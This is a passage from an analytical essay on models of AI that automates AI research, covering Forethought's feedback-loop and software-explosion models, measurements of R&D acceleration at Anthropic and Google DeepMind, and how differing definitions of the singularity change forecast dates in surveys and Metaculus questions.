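Other forecasts from 2025 include both faster and more modest explosions. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, forecasts a faster one, and Forethought's model gives only about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's median forecast. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion driven by software alone would improve algorithms more than about tenfold. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a gain of that size would equal only about one year of ordinary progress, which might leave AGI well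 short of superintelligence.

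## Models of AI that automates AI research, and what has been measured

Forecasts that the transition to superintelligence will take a year or less come mostly from models in which AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. AI could also improve the chips or build more of them, but those routes take longer.

### Three loops and three explosions

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three separate feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, then runs on them and designs better ones still. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and operate the factories, and the extra chips run more AI.

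| Loop | Main delay | Possible gain in effective compute | Chance that progress keeps speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 10¹³ times | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to make the new chips in bulk | A further 10⁶ times | About 65% alone, 75% with software |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | A further 10⁵ times, or 10¹⁴ with solar power from space | About 80% alone, 90% with both others |

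The gains and chances are the authors' estimates, and they assume that neither regulation nor conflict gets in the way.

Each loop might be enough to keep progress accelerating. If software can sustain the acceleration by itself, they call the result a software explosion. If better chips are also needed, they call it an AI-technology explosion, and if robots that build chips are needed too, a full-stack explosion. The full-stack explosion would probably be the most gradual of the three, even though an additional loop can only make progress faster. It happens only if software and chip design were not enough, so it has to wait for factories to be built.

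The production loop is the most likely to produce faster-than-exponential growth, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which already gives exponential growth, and any improvement in their design speeds it up further. For chip technology, Thorstad's own example of ideas getting harder to find is evidence of strong returns. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That is about five doublings of transistor count for each doubling of effort, close to the figure that Davidson and colleagues give for computing power per dollar. If the research workforce had grown in proportion to the transistor count, it would have more than offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

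Who gains power would also depend on which loop drives the explosion. A software explosion would favour whoever owns the leading algorithms and chips, most likely in the United States. An explosion that needed new chips would involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion might favour countries with a strong industrial base, such as China.

### How the software loop can speed up or fizzle

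Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, begins with a toy model in which one AI system writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double AI's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two systems, which write two papers a month.

If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and an infinite series of such doublings would take 8 months in total. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows if each needs more.

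Returns to software research, written r, are the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software doubles when it improves in a way that is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same computers, whether by becoming more capable or by needing less computing power. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

Davidson and Houlden turned this into a fuller model in Forethought's paper of August 2025. It adapts the equation for ideas from semi-endogenous growth theory:

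dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β), with R = L^α · C^(1−α)

S is the quality of AI software and R is the research input, which combines AI labour, L, with computing power for experiments, C. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to computing power. As before, λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, and the higher β is, the faster improvements get harder to find. AI does all the research, so L rises in proportion to S, while C stays fixed.

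Substituting S for L makes the percentage growth rate of software proportional to S^(λα−β). Better software supplies more labour, which raises the growth rate through λα, but the remaining problems are harder, which lowers it through β. Progress speeds up if λα is larger than β, which is the same as the ratio r = λα/β being above 1. With the median values of 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, λα is 0.3 and r is 1.2, only slightly above the threshold for explosive growth.

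### A run by hand

Forethought assumes that AI software has recently doubled every three months, and its median guess is that full automation would at first make software progress eight times as fast. The first doubling would then take about 11.4 days. If λα stays at 0.3, each doubling takes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Each doubling is therefore 3.4 per cent shorter than the last if r is 1.2 (a factor of 0.966), and about 15 per cent longer if r is 0.6 (a factor of 1.149).

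| Doubling | Software afterwards | Days taken, r = 0.6 | Days taken, r = 1.2 | Days taken, r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 2nd | 4 | 13.1 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| 3rd | 8 | 15.1 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| 4th | 16 | 17.3 | 10.3 | 7.9 |
| 5th | 32 | 19.9 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| 6th | 64 | 22.8 | 9.6 | 6.2 |

If r stayed constant, software would become infinite after about 11 months with an r of 1.2, after 100 days with an r of 2.4, and never with an r of 0.6.

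To keep their model from reaching infinity, Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling on what software can achieve with a given amount of computing power. Each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance, measured in doublings. Their median ceiling is 11 years of ordinary AI progress away. Software supplies half of that progress in their model, so reaching the ceiling through software alone takes 22 years' worth of software progress. Software doubled four times a year, which makes the distance about 88 doublings.

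With this ceiling, the time per doubling falls to about 8.6 days around the sixteenth doubling and then rises again. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, which would have taken nearly nine years at the old pace. Since software accounts for only half of AI progress, this amounts to a little more than four years' worth of overall progress.

Most of that speed comes from the initial jump. Software progress is 8 times as fast as before automation on the first day, and it peaks at about 11 times as fast. The feedback loop, which is what Good's argument is about, adds only about a third to the first-day speed. Even with an r of 0.6, software doubles about 12 times in the first year, three times as often as before. A fizzle can therefore begin with a very fast year, at a time when AI can already do all AI research.

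A leading model takes about three months to train, and eight doublings would occur in that time. Most of the early gains would therefore have to come from changes that do not require a full training run, such as better tools around a model or brief additional training, unless training runs became much shorter.

### Which inputs are guesses

Forethought ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

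| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λα, the gain from adding AI researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of r has the best evidence behind it, but only its starting point is a measurement. Epoch AI compared the efficiency of image-recognition software with the number of researchers in the field and arrived at an r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Davidson and Houlden then adjusted the 1.4 in five steps:

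| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after training too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger computers to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
| The easier discoveries are gone by the time AI takes over | 1.2 |

The adjustments almost cancel out, multiplying r by nearly 3 and then dividing it by more than 3. The result is fragile because it depends on the first step, which doubles r based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, r would end at 0.6 and progress would slow down.

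For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much labour. Their equation then gives a speed-up of about 15 times. In a survey of five AI researchers, direct answers implied 10 times and answers about separate sources of speed-up implied 28. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of 8 times is a judgement, since no such workforce has existed. They deliberately set it below these figures, partly because weaker AI will have made some of the easy gains first.

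The ceiling on gains in training efficiency is the weakest input. A human lifetime of learning is thought to take about 10²⁴ calculations, and the authors suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸. Matching human learning efficiency would then be a gain of four orders of magnitude, which they widen to a range of two to six. They add another four to ten for what a learner without the brain's limits might achieve, for example by studying better material without lapses in attention. The largest gain in training efficiency they found in the historical record was two orders of magnitude.

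With these inputs, the model gives the odds already mentioned, about 60 per cent for more than three years of progress in one year and about 20 per cent for more than ten. It also gives about 40 per cent for three years of progress within four months. A version in which AI gradually takes over research raises the odds of ten years in one to about 32 per cent, mainly because it uses more favourable values for r and the ceiling. These percentages reflect Forethought's uncertainty about the inputs, carried through the equations, and are not observed frequencies. Forethought advises against taking more than one significant figure seriously.

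### Does scarce computing power stop the loop?

If 900 times as many researchers share the same chips, each has 1/900 as much computing power for experiments. This is the main reason to take Erdil and Barnett's doubts seriously. They expect software improvements to run out after a roughly tenfold gain.

Davidson and Houlden's equation treats labour and computing power as fairly easy to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 1. Lowering the elasticity to one half turns the median explosion into a brief speed-up. If labour and computing power each start with half the weight, the research input is then 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/C), as in the earlier example of machines and people. With C fixed at 1, it can never exceed 2, however many AI researchers there are. With a λ of 0.6, twice the research input makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. After that, extra labour adds almost nothing, while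 ideas keep getting harder to find, so each doubling takes about 19 per cent longer than the last.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power an experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. In the equation, C would rise with S even without new chips. If C rose in proportion to S, labour and computing power would grow together, the elasticity would no longer matter, and each doubling would take about 22 per cent less time than the last.

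The argument therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be to be informative. Reducing the compute needed per experiment helps if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed, modest size. It helps much less if they have to test each idea at the scale of the largest training runs, because better software makes those runs more capable instead of more numerous.

There is some evidence that small experiments are enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But those predictions were about how one known method behaves as it grows, which is easier than predicting whether a new method will still beat the old one with a thousand times the computing power. Davidson and Houlden add that companies could never afford many experiments at the largest scale, because that scale grew with their budgets,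 and software improved quickly anyway. This is a good argument that software can improve quickly without many large experiments, but it doesn't account for the benefit of moving to new scales every year, which is why their estimate of r drops from 3 to 1.7 when the hardware stops growing.

AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their work by 40 per cent. Davidson and Houlden's median values imply a slowdown of 50 per cent, so on this evidence they have not underestimated the importance of computing power. However, a tenfold cut is much smaller than the roughly thousandfold cut that each automated researcher would face.

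The same disagreement affects how people interpret the speed-up so far. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a gain in staff productivity about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts that requirement at about 40 times in total and calls it far too high. It gives a guess that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough, and reports that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. Davidson and Houlden's median values imply nine, if computing power keeps growing as before. In their equation, software progress rises with the square root of research speed, so it would be three times as fast. Averaging 3 for software with 1 for computing power gives 2, the doubling in overall pace.

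Training time is a separate obstacle. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Including this trade-off barely changes Davidson and Houlden's results, but they let training times shrink in step with progress, and Ord's work on generation time gives reasons to expect a minimum training time.

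I agree with them that a median r of 1.2 is too close to 1, with these objections outstanding, to justify confidence either in a software explosion or that computing power rules one out.

### What Anthropic has measured

These models start from full automation, which no company has reached. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks show what AI systems can do but not how much they speed up AI development. Measuring that speedup requires evidence from inside the companies.

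Anthropic's most quoted figure is that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how fast research progresses. If Claude took over a quarter of the projects and completed them at the rate people used to, its share would be 25 per cent, but progress would be no faster until those people took on other work. If Claude led many small projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, its share could rise a lot with little effect on the next model.

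Choosing what to try next is harder to automate than writing code, and Anthropic has tested it more directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. That is a notable gain for five months, in the ability that would matter most once coding takes little effort, but choosing one good step is a much smaller task than running a good research programme.

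### From more code to more research

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much more research this represents.

Suppose researchers spend half their time on code, and every unit of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instantaneous, they could do twice as much of the other work and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code does not fit these fixed proportions, and in all the models Kwa tried, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive.

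This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. One reader of Kwa's note described a plausible alternative, in which a team can test more ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. The extra code would then come mostly from failed ideas that the team would previously have rejected in discussion.

Asking staff how much faster they work with AI does not reliably measure the speedup. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks for which they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown does not show how AI affects developers' speed in 2026, but the error in their estimates remains more relevant. In its review of Anthropic's February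 risk report, METR (2026) cited earlier research on the difficulty of estimating one's own speedup, the small sample and the framing of the questions as reasons to give the company's staff survey little weight.

Controlled trials are the best remedy in principle, because they randomly assign which tasks people do with AI. They have become harder to run as AI has improved. Developers who rely on AI may refuse to submit tasks that they might then have to do without it, and those are probably the tasks on which it helps most. Trials also measure single tasks, and a company could complete every task twice as fast but still have to wait for a training run before making further progress.

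### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates how fast the models improve rather than how fast individuals work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

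METR concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

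Faster progress can have causes other than a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in its own index had already accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024, around when developers began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That acceleration was as large as the one METR found, and a new training method is a more likely cause than a feedback loop.

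METR therefore tried to separate the causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7. In Davidson and Houlden's accounting, where software accounts for half of progress, software would then be improving about 2.4 times as fast as before. That is above the bottom of their range for full automation, which suggests either that the range starts too low or that AI is making some of the easy gains early, as they warned it might.

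The estimate has two serious weaknesses. First, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Second, outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

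Anthropic's own public estimate was slightly lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. The estimates are so uncertain that the difference between "not yet two" and "about two" matters only because companies attach commitments to such thresholds. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

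### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

This was despite the company's use of AI in its research. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on self-improving AI, gives the company's figures for September. AI made 91.3 per cent of code changes, but only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning that a person gave instructions fewer than three times. In the remaining 88.1 per cent, people set the direction, corrected the work repeatedly or rewrote central parts. The automation of the company's research would therefore look nearly complete or barely begun, depending on whether one counts code changes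 or fully autonomous merge requests.

Yet on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense.

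His remark need not contradict the October report. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow unless research effort kept rising, and AI may now supply much of the extra effort. AI would then be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before. More frequent releases fit this explanation too, since a company can divide the same yearly improvement among more models. The company's pace may also have changed after the period its index covered, but an interview is weaker evidence for that than a new index reading would be.

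Neither company's figures give an estimate of r, because a laboratory would have to observe how its pace changes as AI labour grows while computing power stays the same, and in 2026 both were growing quickly. In the run above, an r of 0.6 and an r of 1.2 differ by only two days at the second doubling, but the sixth doubling takes more than twice as long under one value as under the other. Anyone inside a fully automated laboratory would soon see the difference, but METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is much too wide to reveal it from today's partly automated ones.

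## How the choice of event changes the date

Models of a software explosion measure time from the point when AI takes over all AI research. Some people would call that point the singularity. Others would wait until machines outperform all humans, economic growth accelerates sharply, or people merge with machines. Years could pass between these events, and some might never happen, so a date for the singularity means little unless its author says which event it refers to.

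### What each event implies

| Event | What it implies | What it does not imply | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence explosion | AI designs better AI, and capability rises rapidly | Infinite growth | AI doubles in ability every week for three months, then reaches the limits of its chips |
| Superhuman AI | Machines could do AI research better than people | An intelligence explosion | Electricity is so scarce that training each successor takes ten years |
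| Explosive economic growth | Output doubles in less than three years | Superintelligence | Robots no cleverer than a good electrician build factories that make more robots |
| A fast takeoff | AI gets from the human level to far beyond it in a short time | Loss of control | A system becomes superintelligent within a month, but stops every evening until its makers approve the next day's work |

A few of these events imply others. Machines that can do every task can do every job, because a job consists of tasks. An intelligence explosion that lasts long enough must produce superhuman AI, since people improve far more slowly. A short one might not, because weak systems could improve a hundredfold, stall, and still be worse than people at most things.

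### An invented future with six dates

Consider the following sequence of events, which is invented and not a forecast:

- In year 1, AI takes over all AI research and progress speeds up.
- In year 2, AI passes people in all intellectual work.
- In year 5, AI progress levels off.
- In year 9, world output doubles within a single year for the first time.
- In year 20, human minds merge with machines.

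The date of the singularity in this future depends on the definition:

| Meaning of "singularity" | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion, in today's usual sense | AI improves AI, and progress speeds up | Year 1 |
| Vinge | A mind greater than any human one exists | Year 2 |
| Good | A machine far surpasses every person | Year 2 at the earliest |
| Economists | World output doubles within a year | Year 9 |
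| Kurzweil, 2024 | People merge with AI | Year 20 |
| Mathematics | A quantity becomes infinite | Never |

Good's date is uncertain because his ultraintelligent machine has to be far better than everyone, and the AI of year 2 may be only slightly better. If AI's lead is still small when progress levels off in year 5, Good's machine never exists, even though AI beats everyone at everything. Vinge's date is uncertain because one passage of his 1993 essay suggests that the runaway is essential to the singularity, which would move the date to year 1.

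The economists' date depends on the growth threshold they choose. Explosive growth usually means that output grows by 30 per cent a year. If output grew by 35 per cent in year 8, explosive growth would therefore arrive a year before the first doubling. Kurzweil's opening definition from 2005, a period of rapid and irreversible change, could fit almost any period after year 1.

For a mathematical singularity, in which AI's ability becomes infinite, the answer is "never" only in hindsight. If ability doubled in 16 months, then in 8, then in 4, someone who extended the series would expect it to become infinite in year 3. By year 5 it would still be finite, and nobody would draw the curve that way.

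Some news reports define the singularity as a loss of human control. That definition gives no date here, because none of the five events determines whether people stay in control. They might lose it to the researchers of year 1 or keep it throughout.

The choice of event would have practical consequences if, for example, a parliament passed a law that takes effect at the singularity. If the law defined the singularity as the explosion, it would first apply to a few AI laboratories. If it used the merger instead, it would take effect nineteen years later, in an economy that AI had already remade, and would first apply to people with computers connected to their brains.

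The economists' singularity could even come before Vinge's. If research turned out to be hard to automate but robots spread quickly, output might double in a single year before AI surpassed people in all intellectual work.

### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Real forecasts also give different dates for different events, sometimes when a single person makes them. According to PC Gamer, Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book that AI would reach human intelligence by 2029 and that people would merge with it around 2045. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he kept both dates, though he thought AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029.

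Quoting only Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity makes him sound more cautious about AI than he is. He expects AI to surpass the best humans in most fields by 2029, so by Vinge's definition his forecast puts the singularity at about that date. Vinge's own range ended in 2030, so their forecasts nearly agree.

Comparing Hassabis's forecast with Kurzweil's 2045 is similarly misleading, because the fifteen-year gap is between dates for different events. Hassabis gives an even chance of AGI by 2030, while 2045 is Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Hassabis is slightly less confident than Kurzweil about human-level AI.

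Either of Kurzweil's two dates can also change without the other. If AI passed his test two years early, in 2027, that would be little reason to expect the merger equally early, because connecting brains to computers requires progress in medicine as well as in AI.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

A survey of AI researchers produced a much larger gap, between two events that ought to arrive at about the same time. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. They assigned questions to the researchers at random.

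One group of 1,714 people estimated when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In response to another question, 774 people estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Respondents to both questions were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

| Chance that it is feasible | Every task | Every occupation |
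|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50 per cent | 2047 | 2116 |

Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Yet it is 69 years later. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but suggest several possible causes. Only people who answered the question about tasks were told to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. People who answered the question about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or have overlooked the instruction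 to ignore adoption.

These differences could easily explain a gap of several years. They seem unlikely to explain a 69-year gap if people had a definite event in mind, so many of them probably did not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also lists sensitivity to wording as a known weakness of expert surveys.

Answers also varied with how the question was asked, even when the event stayed the same. Half the researchers gave the years in which they thought the chance of a milestone would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within a set number of years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

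Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the individual answers. Among people who gave years, the median time until there was an even chance that machines could do every task was 20 years, compared with 70 years for every occupation. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could do every occupation within 50 years was 10 per cent.

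He also found that researchers were sharply divided about occupations. For 2080 and 2100, one large group gave full automation almost no chance and another considered it almost certain. The date of 2116 comes from averaging their probabilities, so it poorly describes what either group believed.

Adamczewski pooled both questions, used medians, and obtained a 20 per cent chance by 2048, an even chance by 2073 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. He recommends reporting the range instead of the middle date, which is sensible because 2073 is a compromise between two very different sets of answers. He also found that people reported the date for tasks far more widely than the one for occupations. Readers who saw only the task date, 2047, would have thought AI researchers were much more confident than the full survey suggests.

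The wording of the question affected the date more than the year between surveys did. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date for every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. These shifts of 13 and 48 years are smaller than the 69-year gap between the two dates in the 2023 survey.

A third possible event is the explosion itself. Grace and colleagues asked what would happen after machines could do every task. The median answers were a 20 per cent chance of a dramatic rise in the pace of technological progress within two years, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. Counting from 2047, someone who calls that acceleration the singularity would probably expect it by 2077, but not by 2049.

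The forecast dates themselves are now outdated. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, by 2050. OpenAI announced its solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years after the survey. The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is still useful evidence of the effect of wording, because it also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

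### Later surveys and a reused label

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. In October 2025, Grace wrote in *FAQ*, a note on its methods, that the results were coming soon, but they do not appear to have come out since. Other groups have asked about different events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert date for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at non-physical work is 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century.

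The same abbreviation can refer to different events. Grace and colleagues used HLMI for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses it for "human-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The median date among its forecasters was 2030.

The two results differ by 17 years partly because they use different definitions. The earlier definition includes plumbing and surgery, which the later one leaves out, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The two surveys also had different respondents, and the AI Futures Project describes its forecasters' timelines as fairly aggressive. Nobody can tell from these two surveys how much of the difference comes from the change of definition, so the 17 years don't measure how much expected progress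 has accelerated.

### What Metaculus forecasters have to imagine

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has separate questions for the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. In the second half of 2026 its forecasters expected them in September 2027 and November 2030. The questions have almost the same wording, but *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* shows how much their criteria differ:

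| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test like the one for the Loebner silver prize | Passes a two-hour test with images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Scores 90 per cent on questions about what pronouns refer to, and does as well as the top quarter of students in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school exam | Scores at least 75 per cent in every subject of a broad exam, and 90 per cent on average |
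| Other skills | Learns to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a complicated model car from instructions, and solves 90 per cent of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Forecast | September 2027 | November 2030 |

A system has to meet every condition in its column, so the hardest one determines the date. If each of four conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of being met by some year, the chance that all four would be met by then would be only 41 per cent. School mathematics is trivial for the AI of late 2026, but assembling a model car requires robotics, and a system could solve every Millennium Prize Problem without being able to do it.

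Both questions are about when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so the dates depend partly on when someone runs the tests. A company whose system can prove famous theorems has little reason to test how quickly it learns a 1984 Atari game.

This might explain why the forecasts for the two questions moved by such different amounts. In late October 2025, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the weaker of the two questions, showed dates of October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI. By the second half of 2026, the date for general AI had moved more than two and a half years earlier, but the date for weakly general AI had moved only about six weeks. Forecasters may have believed that AI was progressing much faster without expecting anyone to organise the older tests any sooner.

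Metaculus also has a question about how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first "superintelligent" AI. According to *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, its criteria for "superintelligent" AI are the same as those in the question about general AI. None of them requires superintelligence.

The forecast for that interval was 28 months, although the two separate dates are 38 months apart. The forecasters may differ between the questions, and some may have forgotten to update their answers. But the figures could differ even if the same people answered every question consistently, as this example with three forecasters shows:

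| Forecaster | Weakly general AI | General AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2027 | 2029 | 2 years |
| Second | 2028 | 2034 | 6 years |
| Third | 2033 | 2035 | 2 years |
| Median | 2028 | 2034 | 2 years |

The median dates are six years apart, but the median interval is two years. To find out how long a takeoff will last, it is therefore better to ask about the interval directly than to subtract one published date from another.

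In answer to another Metaculus question, forecasters expected world output to be growing by about 7.4 per cent a year five years after AGI. That is more than twice the recent average but only a quarter of the usual threshold for explosive growth. The figure is rough because only 35 people had answered, but anyone who accepted it and used the economists' definition would not expect a singularity within five years of AGI.

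They also gave a 4.5 per cent chance that somebody would have uploaded a human mind to a computer by then. This is weak evidence against Kurzweil's merger, because uploading a whole mind is more drastic than connecting a living brain to the cloud.

### Stated dates and the events they refer to

The dates below come from surveys, models and individual predictions. The survey and Metaculus dates are either medians or the years in which the estimated chance of the event reaches 50 per cent.

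| Speaker or source | Date of statement | Event | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | Somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine | 1978 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2005, repeated in 2024 | AI reaches the human level and passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005, repeated in 2024 | The singularity, as a merger of people with AI | 2045 |
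| Nordhaus | 2017 | Economic growth accelerates sharply | Not before 2100 |
| Roodman's model | 2020 | World output becomes infinite | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| AI Futures Project, forecasters | 2025 | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
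| Musk | January 2026 | AI is smarter than any human | 2026 or 2027 |
| Hassabis | Early 2026 | AGI arrives | 50 per cent chance by 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI outdoes nine in ten professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if this century |
| Altman | July 2026 | The singularity, undefined | Already here |
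| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2027 |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | General AI | 2030 |

Three forecasts give the year 2047, but for different events. In Roodman's model, world output becomes infinite that year. The researchers of 2023 gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by then. The superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expected AI to outdo most professionals at non-physical work by 2047. AI could do that and still be unable to do physical jobs such as bricklaying. The forecasts do not support one another just because they share a date.

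Comparing forecasts of the same event removes some of the disagreement, as it does for Vinge and Kurzweil, but sometimes increases it. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 for AI that beats nine in ten professionals at most of their non-physical work, which is in most respects an easier standard. If the two groups had forecast the same event, their dates would probably have been even further apart.

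## Why forecasts of the same event differ

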